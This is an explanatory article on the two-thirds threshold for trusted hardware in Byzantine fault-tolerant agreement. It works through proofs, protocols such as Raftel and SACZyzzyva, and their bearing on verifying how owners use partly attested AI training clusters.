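# The two-thirds threshold for trusted hardware in Byzantine agreement, and whether it applies to AI training clusters that are only partly attested

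## Agreement among faulty computers, and checks on AI clusters

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting a group of computers to settle on a single answer when some of them may be broken or controlled by an attacker. Blockchains need a solution to it, and so does any file system that keeps copies on several machines and cannot assume that all of them are honest. There is a hard limit on how many bad machines a group can tolerate. Small pieces of tamper-resistant hardware inside the machines can raise that limit, but *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (Gunn, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that they do so only when more than two thirds of the machines have one. *Breaking Fault Lines* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) arrived at the same threshold.

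An AI training cluster can be a similar mixture of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training. Some accelerators can attest, which means that the hardware signs a statement about its identity and the software or settings it is running, while others cannot. If 70,000 of a cluster's 100,000 accelerators can attest, the share is above two thirds. Does that matter to an outsider who wants to check what the owner did with the cluster?

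If the theorem carried over to AI clusters, only attesting chips beyond the first 66,000 or so would raise the number of cheating machines the cluster could tolerate. Nobody seems to have argued in print whether it does, so anyone who wants the argument has to reconstruct it from the separate literatures on agreement and on checking AI developers.

### Three nodes and four nodes

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the agreement problem as a story. A commanding general sends an order, attack or retreat, to two lieutenants, and one of the three men is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell which happened. The paper shows that no procedure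 gets the loyal men to agree in every case. With a third lieutenant, they can agree if the lieutenants pass on what they heard and each follows the majority.

In computing terms, each general is a node, one computer taking part in a protocol. Here *n* is the number of nodes and *f* is the number of faulty ones the group must tolerate. A node with a crash fault only stops responding, while a node with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including lie and collude with other faulty nodes. An agreement protocol should provide both safety, which means that no two honest nodes ever decide differently, and liveness, which means that the nodes eventually decide. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, nodes that never decide anything satisfy safety.

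The network makes it hard to have both safety and liveness. Most of the relevant work assumes partial synchrony, which Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer introduced in the 1980s in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In the version that later protocols mostly use, messages may take arbitrarily long for an unknown period, after which they arrive within a fixed bound. During that period, a node cannot distinguish a crashed neighbour from a slow one. The protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which became a template for later ones, guarantees safety however late the messages are, but guarantees liveness only once the network recovers.

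Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, must choose between X and Y, two candidates for the next entry in a shared record, and one node may be faulty. A faulty node may never answer, so the nodes cannot wait for all three votes, and two matching votes must be enough to decide. A set of nodes whose matching votes are enough to decide is a quorum. If C is Byzantine and the link between A and B is slow, C can send A a vote for X and B a vote for Y. A also votes for X, so it has two votes for X and decides X. B votes for Y and decides Y in the same way, so safety fails even though A and B both followed the rules.

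With a fourth node, D, the quorum becomes three out of four. C can still send contradictory votes, but X and Y now each need two honest votes besides C's. Both reaching a quorum would take four honest votes, and the three honest nodes have only one each. If the votes split so that neither side reaches three, real protocols start another round under a new leader, which delays agreement but doesn't compromise safety.

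Castro and Liskov give the general count. A node must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f* nodes, because the other *f* may be faulty and silent. But the silent ones may be honest and slow, and then up to *f* of the answers came from liars. The honest answers, of which there are at least *n* − 2*f*, have to outnumber the false ones:

*n* − 2*f* > *f*, which is the same as *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

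Quorum overlap gives the same threshold. Two quorums of *n* − *f* nodes share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If that overlap is at least *f* + 1, which requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, it includes an honest node, which will not vote for conflicting values. If nodes can only crash, none of them votes for conflicting values, so one shared member is enough and the requirement falls to *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Dwork and colleagues proved that no protocol can work with fewer nodes under partial synchrony. A group of 100 nodes can therefore survive 49 crashes but only 33 Byzantine faults.

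The Byzantine limit holds even when every node signs its messages. Signed votes for both X and Y from the same node prove that it cheated, but A and B can compare those votes only after both have decided. If messages had a known deadline, the nodes could compare votes before deciding, and signatures would help a great deal. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, gives a protocol for that easier setting in which the honest nodes always agree on what a given sender sent, however many of the others are corrupt.

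### A counter that exposes a double vote

A group without trusted hardware therefore needs *f* extra nodes to protect itself against equivocation, which means telling different parties different things at the same step of a protocol. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues gave equivocation its name and proposed putting a tamper-resistant log inside each machine. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the log to little more than a counter and a key. Both designs use a trusted component, which is hardware inside a node that follows its program even when the rest of the node is hostile. Designers often build one from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's owner.

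*Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Veronese, Correia and colleagues, describes a very simple version. The node passes a message to the component, which adds one to its counter and signs the message together with the new number. The component never gives two messages the same number, and its counter never goes backwards or skips a number. The other nodes check the signature and accept messages only in unbroken sequence.

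Go back to the three nodes, and suppose that the last message everyone has from C carries the number 40.

1. C has its component certify a vote for X. The vote comes out with the number 41, and C sends it to A.
2. C also wants to send B a vote for Y. The component will not put 41 on a second message, so the vote for Y comes out with the number 42.
3. B has 40 and receives 42. There is a hole at 41, so B sets the new vote aside and asks for the missing message.
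4. If C hands over number 41, B learns that C's vote at this step was for X. If C refuses, B can get the message from A once the link recovers, and until then C is no different from a node that has gone silent.

C can no longer get A and B to decide differently. The most it can do is withhold messages, much like a crashed node, so the limit falls back to the one for crash faults. When every node has a component that prevents equivocation, *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 is enough. The group of 100 can now survive 49 Byzantine faults instead of 33.

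The scheme needs both the counter and the signature. Signatures without the counter fail for the reason already given. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, proved that preventing equivocation does not lower the 3*f* + 1 limit unless nodes can also pass on a message in a form that any third party can check. In the example, B must be able to check that the copy of number 41 it got from A really came from C.

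Such a component cannot make a node send anything. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) makes the general point that the hardware prevents equivocation but does not guarantee delivery, and is therefore a weaker assumption than a network with known deadlines. A bare counter also doesn't check whether a message is true. It can assign the number 41 to a false statement, and ensures only that everybody who accepts number 41 accepts the same statement. Veronese and colleagues also concede that their protocol works only if the tamper-proofing holds. They count this as a real disadvantage where an attacker has physical access to the machine, and the owner of an AI cluster has physical access to every machine in it.

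The 3*f* + 1 limit applies when no node has the trusted hardware, and the 2*f* + 1 limit applies when every node has it. Gunn and colleagues thought such uniform groups unrealistic, because new hardware arrives gradually and people stop trusting old hardware once somebody finds a vulnerability in it. Wen and colleagues add that cloud providers offer TEEs only on some machine types and in some regions. The two-thirds theorem is about groups in which only some nodes have the hardware.

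### What a verifier wants to know about an AI cluster

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of accelerators work together for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the model's numerical weights to fit its training data. The usual measure of a run's size is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Governments might want to attach conditions to the largest runs, such as requiring a model to undergo agreed safety tests before anyone deploys it widely. Rival governments would want to know that the other side was keeping to those conditions.

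*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how compliance with such agreements could be checked. It borrows two terms from computer security: the prover is the party that claims to follow the rule, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. The prover can be a company or a state. The verifier can be a government body or a third party, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for nuclear material. The prover first declares, in confidence, which large clusters it owns and what it used them for, and the verifier then tests whether the declarations are correct and complete. The best evidence is model weights, data and code, which a prover least wants to hand over. Hardware that can certify a fact about a computation while keeping the rest secret would therefore be very useful, but Baker and colleagues expect that it will probably remain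 possible to circumvent checks built into chips until substantial further research has been done.

The verifier asks whether the declared work was as the prover described it, and whether the prover did any other work. Baker and colleagues split each question in two, which gives four subgoals. The examples of cheating below apply these subgoals to the cluster of 100,000.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | How a prover might cheat |
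|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work took place as declared | It declares a weather simulation on 20,000 accelerators that were really training a model |
| 1.B | Declared work, if the declaration is accurate, meets the rule | It openly declares a run on prohibited data and hopes that nobody notices |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared | It leaves a three-month run on 30,000 accelerators out of its declaration |
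| 2.B | The prover has no large-scale cluster that it failed to declare | It trains at a second site that appears in no declaration |

Subgoals 2.A and 2.B both concern undeclared workloads, meaning computation that the prover runs without reporting it. Subgoal 2.B is a separate problem because it concerns computers the verifier does not know about, whether in a known data centre or a separate building. Attestations from 70,000 known chips are no evidence about unknown ones. Coverage is the share of a fleet that can produce valid attestations, counted here by chips, and the cluster's figure of 70 percent depends on a complete list of them. If the same owner had another 50,000 accelerators at a hidden site, none of them attesting, coverage of the whole fleet would be about 47 percent, but the verifier would still calculate 70 percent.

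Baker and colleagues loosely define "large-scale" as any job big enough to keep several thousand top-grade AI chips busy for months. They suggest that a practical regime might set a higher minimum, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. The 30,000 accelerators that cannot attest are a large-scale cluster by themselves under the lower minimum, but not under the higher one.

The argument for the four subgoals is logical and does not depend on any experiment. If all four hold, no large-scale use of the prover's chips could break the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover could still do half of a forbidden run in the unreported hours of a declared cluster and the other half at a hidden site, staying under the threshold in both places. They suggest adding a margin, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal.

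They also argue that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a prover who means to cheat will do it where the risk of detection is lowest. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a violation of 1.A, 1.B or 2.A, but only a 30 percent chance of catching a hidden cluster. A prover who knows this will hide a cluster, so the real chance of detection is about 30 percent. Having more of the declared accelerators attest might well raise the 95 percent to 99, but it wouldn't make a hidden cluster any easier to catch.

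## The two-thirds theorem and its proof

A group of 100 nodes can survive 33 Byzantine faults if none of its nodes has a trusted component, and 49 if all of them have one. If 50 of them have one, the group can still survive only 33, rather than the 41 that would be halfway between.

This follows from a theorem that Gunn and colleagues proved about mixed groups. Write *m* for the number of nodes with a trusted component, and let the *f* faults strike any of the *n* nodes, whether or not those nodes have one. Under partial synchrony, a protocol can provide both safety and liveness only if at least one of these inequalities holds:

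*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

*m* ≥ 2*f* + 1

In the paper's own notation *b* is the number of nodes without the hardware, so *m* appears there as *n* − *b*.

The inequality for *n* is the classical limit for groups with no trusted hardware. The inequality for *m* is the limit for fully equipped groups, except that only the trusted nodes count towards it. With 50 trusted nodes out of 100, the *m* inequality holds up to *f* = 24 and the *n* inequality holds up to *f* = 33, so the trusted nodes do not raise the limit on *f*.

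The two-thirds figure takes a little algebra. Trusted hardware raises a group's tolerance only if the group can survive some number of faults *f* for which *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 is false. In that case *n* ≤ 3*f*, so *f* is at least *n*/3. The *m* inequality then has to hold, which gives

*m* ≥ 2*f* + 1 ≥ 2*n*/3 + 1.

So *m* must be more than two thirds of *n*. That isn't always enough, because faults come in whole numbers. Sixty-seven nodes are more than two thirds of 100, but surviving a 34th fault takes 2 × 34 + 1 = 69 trusted nodes. In a large group, the shortfall is never more than two nodes.

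### How the proof works

Gunn and colleagues suppose that both inequalities fail, and then construct an attack that defeats any protocol whatever.

The proof begins with liveness. The protocol must reach a decision even if *f* nodes crash before sending any messages, and those could be any *f* nodes. So any *n* − *f* nodes must be able to decide among themselves. Since a slow node looks the same as a crashed one, these nodes will sometimes decide while the others are still running. Every set of *n* − *f* nodes is therefore a quorum.

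Changing the voting rule, for example by giving each trusted node two votes, does not avoid this, because the proof defines a quorum without counting votes. A set of nodes is a quorum if, in at least one possible run of the protocol, some honest member decides while the honest members hear nothing from outside the set. Liveness makes every set of *n* − *f* nodes a quorum in this sense, whatever the vote weights.

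Now number the nodes from 1 to *n*. The first *n* − *f* of them form one quorum, and the last *n* − *f* form another. Each quorum leaves out *f* nodes at one end of the row, so the two share the *n* − 2*f* nodes in the middle. Call the three parts Left, Middle and Right. (If *n* were 2*f* or less there would be no Middle, and two separate quorums could decide differently without any node lying.)

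Suppose that every node in Middle is faulty and that none of them has a trusted component. Compare three runs of the same protocol:

1. Messages to and from Right are very slow. A node in Left proposes X, and Left decides X after hearing only from Left and Middle.
2. Messages to and from Left are very slow. A node in Right proposes Y, and Right decides Y after hearing only from Middle and Right.
3. Only the messages between Left and Right are slow. A node in Left proposes X and a node in Right proposes Y. The nodes in Middle behave towards Left exactly as in run 1, and towards Right exactly as in run 2.

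In run 3, the nodes in Left receive the same messages as in run 1, so they decide X. The nodes in Right receive the same messages as in run 2, so they decide Y. All of these nodes are honest, yet they decide differently. The delay has to last only until both sides have decided, so partial synchrony permits it.

A trusted node in Middle could prevent the attack, because its trusted component would not certify both stories. Any two quorums in a safe protocol must therefore share at least one node that is honest or trusted.

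The attack requires all *n* − 2*f* nodes in Middle to be both faulty and untrusted. There are enough faults if *n* − 2*f* ≤ *f*, which is the same as *n* ≤ 3*f*. There are enough untrusted nodes if *n* − *m* ≥ *n* − 2*f*, which is the same as *m* ≤ 2*f*. Both conditions hold exactly when *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 and *m* ≥ 2*f* + 1 are both false. A protocol can therefore resist the attack only if at least one of these last two inequalities holds, as the theorem states.

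The trusted components in Left and Right worked perfectly but made no difference, because the nodes containing them were honest anyway. A trusted component restrains only its own node, and an attacker who can choose which nodes to corrupt will choose nodes without one while there are enough of them. Extra trusted nodes start to help only when the attacker runs short of untrusted ones.

Better hardware would not change the threshold either, because the trusted nodes never misbehave during the attack. The theorem therefore holds even if they can fail only by crashing, and the threshold is the same for a TEE that runs the entire protocol as for a bare counter.

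Wen and colleagues reach the same limit differently. They divide the nodes into three groups of at most *f* nodes each, one of which contains only untrusted nodes. Each group then behaves like a single node, so the problem reduces to agreement among three nodes, one of them Byzantine, which is impossible. Suppose 100 nodes, 80 of them trusted, must survive 40 faults. The groups could be two sets of 40 trusted nodes and the 20 untrusted nodes. The untrusted nodes can deceive both trusted groups because the protocol must be able to decide on 60 votes, in case the other 40 nodes have crashed. Each trusted group can reach 60 with its own 40 honest votes and 20 false ones.

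### Six nodes, with four or five trusted

The smallest useful example has six nodes and two faults. Ordinary protocols would need 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 nodes to reach agreement, and the theorem requires 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 of the six to be trusted.

Suppose first that only four of the six nodes, T1 to T4, are trusted, which is exactly two thirds. An attacker controls the other two, U1 and U2. Any four nodes must be able to decide, because the other two may have crashed. Now suppose the connection between the pair T1 and T2 and the pair T3 and T4 is slow. U1 and U2 send votes for X to T1 and T2, and votes for Y to T3 and T4. T1 and T2 each have four votes for X, counting their own two and those from U1 and U2, so they decide X. T3 and T4 likewise have four votes for Y and decide Y. The trusted nodes have reached conflicting decisions even though they all followed the rules and their hardware had no faults.

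If a fifth trusted node, T5, replaces U2, the attacker may still corrupt two nodes, say U1 and the untrusted part of T5. U1 can vote both ways as before, but T5's counter prevents it from doing the same. If T5 sends its vote for X to T1 and T2, T3 and T4 see a gap in its numbering and set its vote for Y aside. X gets four votes, but Y gets only three, from T3, T4 and U1. T3 and T4 must wait for the connection to recover, and then they learn about X.

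The attacker could not have done better with another choice of nodes. Any two sets of four nodes out of six share at least two nodes, and only one node is untrusted, so at least one of the shared nodes is trusted.

With four trusted nodes, the group can survive one fault, the same as with none. With five, it can survive two. A sixth doesn't raise that number, because surviving three faults would take either ten nodes or seven trusted ones.

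### A protocol that reaches the limit

Two crude designs are enough to reach the limit set by the impossibility proof. If *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, the group can ignore its trusted hardware and run an ordinary protocol such as the one by Castro and Liskov. If *m* ≥ 2*f* + 1, the trusted nodes can agree among themselves, using a protocol for groups in which every node has trusted hardware. Every other node then accepts a result once *f* + 1 trusted nodes have reported it, since at least one of those is honest.

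One of these two designs always reaches the limit. No blend of trusted and untrusted votes, however ingenious, survives more faults than the better of the two. Wen and colleagues express this in a single formula:

*f* < max(*n*/3, *m*/2).

The formula is equivalent to the two inequalities because, for whole numbers, *f* < *n*/3 means the same as *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, and *f* < *m*/2 means the same as *m* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

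Their protocol, Raftel, does not have to ignore anybody. It accepts two kinds of quorum and uses whichever fills up first:

- A trusted quorum consists only of votes from trusted nodes. It needs more than half of them, and at least *f* + 1. In symbols, its size is max(⌊*m*/2⌋ + 1, *f* + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down.
- A mixed quorum consists of *n* − *f* votes from any nodes at all.

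The danger is that X gets a quorum of one kind while Y gets a quorum of the other. Raftel is safe only if any two quorums, of either kind, share a node that cannot vote for both X and Y. With 100 nodes, 80 of them trusted, and *f* = 39, the largest value the formula permits, a trusted quorum is 41 votes and a mixed quorum is 61.

Two mixed quorums share at least *n* − 2*f* nodes, here 22. Only 20 nodes are untrusted, so at least two of the shared nodes are trusted. The same reasoning works whenever *m* ≥ 2*f* + 1, because at most *n* − 2*f* − 1 nodes are then untrusted, too few to fill the overlap. If instead *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, the overlap includes an honest node, as in an ordinary protocol.

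**A trusted quorum and a mixed quorum** share at least (*f* + 1) + (*n* − *f*) − *n* = 1 node. In the example they share at least two, since 41 + 61 = 102 and there are only 100 nodes. Every shared node is trusted, because the trusted quorum contains only trusted nodes.

**Two trusted quorums** each contain more than half of the trusted nodes, so they overlap. Here they have 82 votes between them but there are only 80 trusted nodes, so again at least two trusted nodes are in both.

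Raftel also needs enough votes to make progress. When 39 of the 100 nodes are silent, the 61 honest ones are just enough to form a mixed quorum.

The table applies the formula to groups of 100 nodes. The tolerance in the last column is the larger of the two figures before it.

| Trusted nodes (*m*) | Faults survivable by ignoring the hardware | Faults survivable by ignoring untrusted nodes | Tolerance of the group |
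|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| 50 | 33 | 24 | 33 |
| 67 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 68 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 69 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| 71 | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| 80 | 33 | 39 | 39 |
| 90 | 33 | 44 | 44 |
| 99 | 33 | 49 | 49 |
| 100 | 33 | 49 | 49 |

Tolerance rises gradually past two thirds, although Wen and colleagues call this a sharp threshold. It stays at 33 faults up to 68 trusted nodes, then rises by one fault for every two further trusted nodes, reaching 49. A group with 69 trusted nodes tolerates only one more fault than a group with 68, and most of the improvement comes well above the threshold.

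The result at the right-hand end of that line, where every server has a trusted component, is much older than the theorem. In *How to Tolerate Half Less One Byzantine Nodes in Practical Distributed Systems*, Correia, Neves and Veríssimo presented what they describe as the first design to cut the requirement from 3*f* + 1 servers to 2*f* + 1. The trusted components had their own private network, and assigned each message a place in the common order once enough servers had presented the same fingerprint of it. This saved between a quarter and a third of the machines. Correia and colleagues point out that an extra server costs more than its hardware, because it should also run differently designed software. Otherwise one flaw could bring down several servers at once.

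Recent work on blockchains reaches the same end point. *SoK* (2026), a survey of design choices in the Tendermint family of agreement protocols, reports a construction that raises the tolerable share of Byzantine participants from below one third to below one half by giving every participant trusted hardware. The survey adds that this share is a count of participants. It applies to voting power only if all participants have the same amount, and many blockchains give some more than others.

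Gunn and colleagues stated the two-thirds result in the abstract of their 2019 paper. Their poster from the same year lists it as a "New result", with a chart of tolerable faults for every mixture of trusted and untrusted nodes. Wen and colleagues later described the threshold as "previously overlooked" and did not cite the 2019 paper. They deserve credit for a second proof and for a protocol, Raftel, but not for discovering the threshold. Gunn and colleagues had remarked that an important part of the design space remained unexplored, and Raftel filled a gap there because it works for any mixture, including those between two-thirds and full coverage.

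### Faster agreement below the threshold

Trusted nodes can make agreement faster even when there are too few of them to raise the fault tolerance. One trusted node in the right place provides much of this speedup.

The right place is usually the leader, the node that proposes what the others should agree on. In Zyzzyva, an older protocol without trusted hardware, the leader puts requests in order and the other nodes carry them out before checking with each other that they all received the same order. The client, the program that sent the request, counts the replies. If all 3*f* + 1 nodes give matching replies, the request is complete. If even one node is slow, the client has to start a fallback procedure with at least two more rounds of messages. The variant Zyzzyva5 avoids the fallback but needs 5*f* + 1 nodes.

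Gunn and colleagues designed SACZyzzyva to avoid the fallback while using only 3*f* + 1 nodes. The leader's trusted counter numbers each request, so the leader can't give two nodes different requests under the same number. The client can then accept a result after 2*f* + 1 matching replies, without waiting for the slow nodes.

The counter matters most when a leader fails and a new one must work out what the group has already done. The new leader collects reports from 2*f* + 1 nodes. In Zyzzyva, a request survives the change of leader only if *f* + 1 of those reports contain it. Up to *f* reports may come from dishonest nodes, so the client can be sure its request will survive only if every honest node has processed it. In SACZyzzyva, one report is enough, because only one request can carry the old leader's signature for a given number. The new leader is certain to receive such a report, because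 any 2*f* + 1 nodes include at least one honest node from the 2*f* + 1 that replied to the client.

Only the current leader uses its counter, but the group needs *f* + 1 nodes with counters so that at least one honest node is always available to lead. With 100 nodes and *f* = 33, 34 nodes need counters, one counter is in use at a time, and the group still tolerates 33 faults.

Gunn and colleagues compared SACZyzzyva with Zyzzyva5 on Amazon's cloud. Within one data centre, each additional node added 35 microseconds to SACZyzzyva's response time and 37 to Zyzzyva5's. The more important difference is that SACZyzzyva needs three more nodes to survive one more fault, while Zyzzyva5 needs five. Surviving one more fault therefore adds about 105 microseconds to SACZyzzyva's response time and 185 to Zyzzyva5's.

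When the nodes were spread across Frankfurt, Ohio and Sydney, SACZyzzyva's response time rose by 25 microseconds for each added node, compared with 8 for Zyzzyva5. SACZyzzyva was still faster overall because it can finish with replies from two thirds of the nodes, without waiting for those across the Pacific, while Zyzzyva5 needs replies from four fifths. These tests covered only runs without faults, so they do not measure how quickly SACZyzzyva replaces a bad leader. They also simulated the trusted hardware, although a check on a real machine gave similar timings.

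Raftel is fast for two reasons. A trusted leader needs one round of voting where an untrusted leader needs three, because the additional rounds guard against a leader that sends different proposals to different nodes. A trusted quorum is also smaller than a mixed one, so the leader waits for fewer votes. Wen and colleagues tested Raftel on up to 97 cloud machines equipped with SGX, Intel's TEE. Most of their tests used *n* = 3*f* + 1 and *m* = *f* + 1, with trusted nodes as leaders. With these settings, the largest group had 33 trusted nodes out of 97 and could tolerate 32 faults, the same number as 97 ordinary nodes.

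With 100 milliseconds of delay added to each round trip to imitate a worldwide network, Raftel had roughly twice the throughput of HotStuff, a leading protocol without trusted hardware. At 32 faults, its delay before a decision was also 61 percent lower than HotStuff's. Without any trusted nodes, Raftel performed about as well as HotStuff.

Raftel did less well against protocols that require trusted hardware in every node. Even Chained-Raftel, a faster version that starts on the next decision before finishing the last, had 18.9 percent lower throughput and 21.2 percent longer delays than Achilles, one of these protocols. To tolerate 32 faults, a Raftel leader must send each proposal to 97 nodes, while an Achilles leader sends it to 65. On a fast local network, plain Raftel was also generally slower than Damysus, another protocol that requires trusted hardware in every node. Wen and colleagues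 suggest that when messages travel quickly, the extra nodes and checks slow Raftel down more than having fewer rounds of voting speeds it up.

They also measured the effects of trusted leaders and trusted quorums on speed separately. On the local network, trusted leaders alone did slightly better than trusted quorums alone, and having both did best, though the differences were not large. When *m* is only *f* + 1, a trusted quorum needs a vote from every trusted node, so a single silent one forces the leader back to a mixed quorum and removes the benefit. The crash tests covered only leaders. In a group of 25 whose leader crashed after 10 seconds, work resumed at 13.3 seconds if that leader had been trusted and at 13.7 seconds if it had not.

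A protocol can give up some fault tolerance to run faster. In *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment*, Gao, Dang and colleagues (2022) adapted Raft, a popular protocol that assumes nodes fail only by crashing. Their version, MRaft, runs inside a TEE on the nodes that have one, and favours those nodes when it chooses a leader. They tested it on machines in five data centres in North America, Europe and Asia, with half of the nodes trusted. It had higher throughput and shorter delays than both Castro and Liskov's protocol and a version of Raft with a TEE in every node. But the prototype had no procedure for an untrusted leader and waited for a trusted one, so the results cover only the favourable case in which the leader is trusted.

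MRaft needs 3*f* + 2 nodes to tolerate *f* faults, one more than an ordinary protocol without trusted hardware, because of the way it elects leaders. If 2*f* + 1 votes were enough to win, a candidate that had missed some recent decisions could win with its own vote, the votes of *f* lying nodes, and the votes of *f* honest nodes that had missed the same decisions. As leader, it might then undo what the group had already agreed. Gao and colleagues therefore require 2*f* + 2 votes, so that at least one must come from an honest node with up-to-date records, which won't vote for a candidate whose records are older than its own. Since *f* nodes may be silent during an election, the group must have *f* + (2*f* + 2) = 3*f* + 2 members. With 100 nodes, half of them trusted, MRaft can survive 32 faults, one fewer than the same group could survive with no trusted hardware.

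## Which assumptions produce the two-thirds figure

The theorem depends on four assumptions: messages may be delayed for an unknown length of time, an attacker may choose which nodes to corrupt, each trusted component restrains only the node that contains it, and the nodes must agree on one value. Changing any of these assumptions can shift or remove the two-thirds threshold.

### Deadlines and signatures

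In a synchronous network, every message between honest nodes arrives within a known time, say one second. If the nodes also sign their messages, 100 of them can reach agreement despite 49 Byzantine faults, with no trusted hardware. Under partial synchrony, tolerating 49 faults requires 99 trusted nodes.

The attack in the proof works only if Left and Right receive no messages from each other until both have decided. With a one-second deadline for message delivery, Left can wait that long before deciding. If Right is honest, its messages arrive in that time, along with copies of the votes Middle signed for Y. Left then has contradictory signed votes from Middle's nodes before it decides.

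Katz describes Dolev and Strong's standard protocol for broadcast, a related problem in which one sender has to get the same message to everybody. The protocol runs in rounds, each as long as the deadline. The sender signs its message and sends it in round 1. After that, any node that receives a new message adds its own signature and passes it on to everyone. A node accepts a message that arrives in round *i* only if it carries signatures from *i* different nodes, including the sender. After *n* − 1 rounds, a node that has accepted exactly one message outputs it, and a node that has accepted none or several outputs a fixed default.

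In the same group of three nodes, A, B and C, a dishonest sender C might send X to A and Y to B. In round 2, A passes X to B and B passes Y to A. Both now hold X and Y with C's signature on each, so both output the default. In a larger group, C might hold a message back until the last round, so that whoever receives it has no time to pass it on. But by then the message needs *n* − 1 signatures, so every node except the recipient must have signed it, and the honest ones passed it on when they signed.

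Broadcast therefore tolerates any number of faults, but agreement requires most nodes to be honest. With an honest majority, each node can broadcast its own proposal and then adopt the majority's. No protocol can do better. If 50 honest nodes propose X, and 50 faulty nodes behave exactly like honest nodes that propose Y, nothing distinguishes the honest half from the faulty half. A trusted counter would not help, because the faulty nodes never send conflicting messages.

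With a deadline but no signatures, the limit is again below one third, as in the original story of the generals, because A cannot prove to B what C told it. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* points out that a safe deadline often has to be very long, which makes the protocols slow. With 100 nodes, the protocol above takes 99 rounds. If messages miss the deadline, the guarantee no longer holds. If the copies that A and B exchanged had both been late, A would have output X and B would have output Y.

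### Where the faults can fall

Gunn and colleagues assume in their theorem that all *f* faults can fall on untrusted nodes. Much of the two-thirds figure comes from this cautious assumption. Fewer of the untrusted nodes may be hostile than in this worst case, for example because they belong to different owners or run different software.

Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009), in *UpRight Cluster Services*, describe a software library that counts Byzantine faults separately from milder ones. Let *u* be the number of faults of any sort that the group must survive while still making progress, and let *r* be the number of those that are Byzantine. To put requests in order, UpRight needs

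*n* ≥ 2*u* + *r* + 1

nodes. With *r* = 0 this is the limit for crash faults, and with *r* = *u* it is the ordinary Byzantine limit. Each Byzantine fault costs one extra machine. A service that can survive two crashes has five machines, and a sixth lets it survive if one of the two faulty machines is lying.

The UpRight paper gives the formula as standard and doesn't prove that a system with fewer nodes would fail, but the overlap argument proves this. Quorums now have *n* − *u* members, so two of them may share only *n* − 2*u* nodes. If *n* − 2*u* is no more than *r*, the shared nodes can all be Byzantine, and the attack with Left, Middle and Right succeeds. If it is at least *r* + 1, at least one shared node will not vote both ways.

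UpRight's milder faults are omissions, in which a node fails to send some messages but never sends an incorrect one. A hostile machine with a trusted component doesn't automatically fit this definition, because it can still send anything its owner likes. If the component is a TEE that runs the whole protocol, the other nodes can ignore everything the TEE hasn't signed. The owner can then only delay or drop messages, which amounts to an omission. If the component is only a counter, the other nodes must also check that the protocol allows each message, given the messages before it.

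Now let *u* = *f*, and let *r* be the number of untrusted nodes that can turn Byzantine. An attacker with a free choice will corrupt untrusted nodes until either the budget of *f* or the supply of *n* − *m* runs out. So *r* is the smaller of the two numbers, and the bound becomes

*n* ≥ 2*f* + min(*n* − *m*, *f*) + 1.

If *f* is smaller, this is *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. If *n* − *m* is smaller, it is *n* ≥ 2*f* + (*n* − *m*) + 1, which rearranges to *m* ≥ 2*f* + 1. These are the theorem's two inequalities, so the UpRight formula gives the two-thirds threshold when the attacker has a free choice.

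Suppose instead that 60 of 100 nodes are trusted, and that there is good reason to believe at most 10 of the other 40 can be Byzantine at once. By the theorem, the group survives 33 faults. With *r* = 10, the formula requires 2*u* + 11 ≤ 100, so the group survives 44. An attacker could control 10 untrusted machines and 34 trusted ones, and the remaining 56 nodes would still reach agreement. The group would survive 39 faults if *r* were 20, and 34 if *r* were 30.

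The formula would also give 44 if no node had trusted hardware, but 34 of the faults would then have to be accidental breakdowns, whereas with the hardware the system can tolerate those 34 even if they are hostile.

All of this depends on the figure of 10, and the hardware supplies no evidence for it. UpRight's designers mostly had accidents in mind, such as lost disk sectors. They concede that there may be no feasible way to survive a software bug that lets an intruder take over every machine. If the 40 untrusted nodes all have the same owner, that owner can make *r* equal to 40, and no protocol for this group can then guarantee progress.

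The theorem is about safety and liveness together, and safety alone requires far fewer trusted nodes. Suppose 60 of the 100 nodes are trusted and every decision requires 71 votes. Any two sets of 71 nodes share at least 42, and only 40 nodes are untrusted, so at least two trusted nodes are in both sets. The untrusted nodes therefore can't produce two conflicting decisions, even if all 40 send false messages. They can still stop the group from making decisions by not voting, because only 60 votes are then left. Sixty percent is enough to prevent conflicting decisions if it is acceptable for the group to halt.

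### Other forms of trusted help

Trusted components help one whole node at a time. In *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen studied a finer-grained alternative, in which channels each link three nodes and deliver anything one of them sends to the other two in identical form. They chose groups of three because equivocation always involves a liar and two honest nodes that hear different things.

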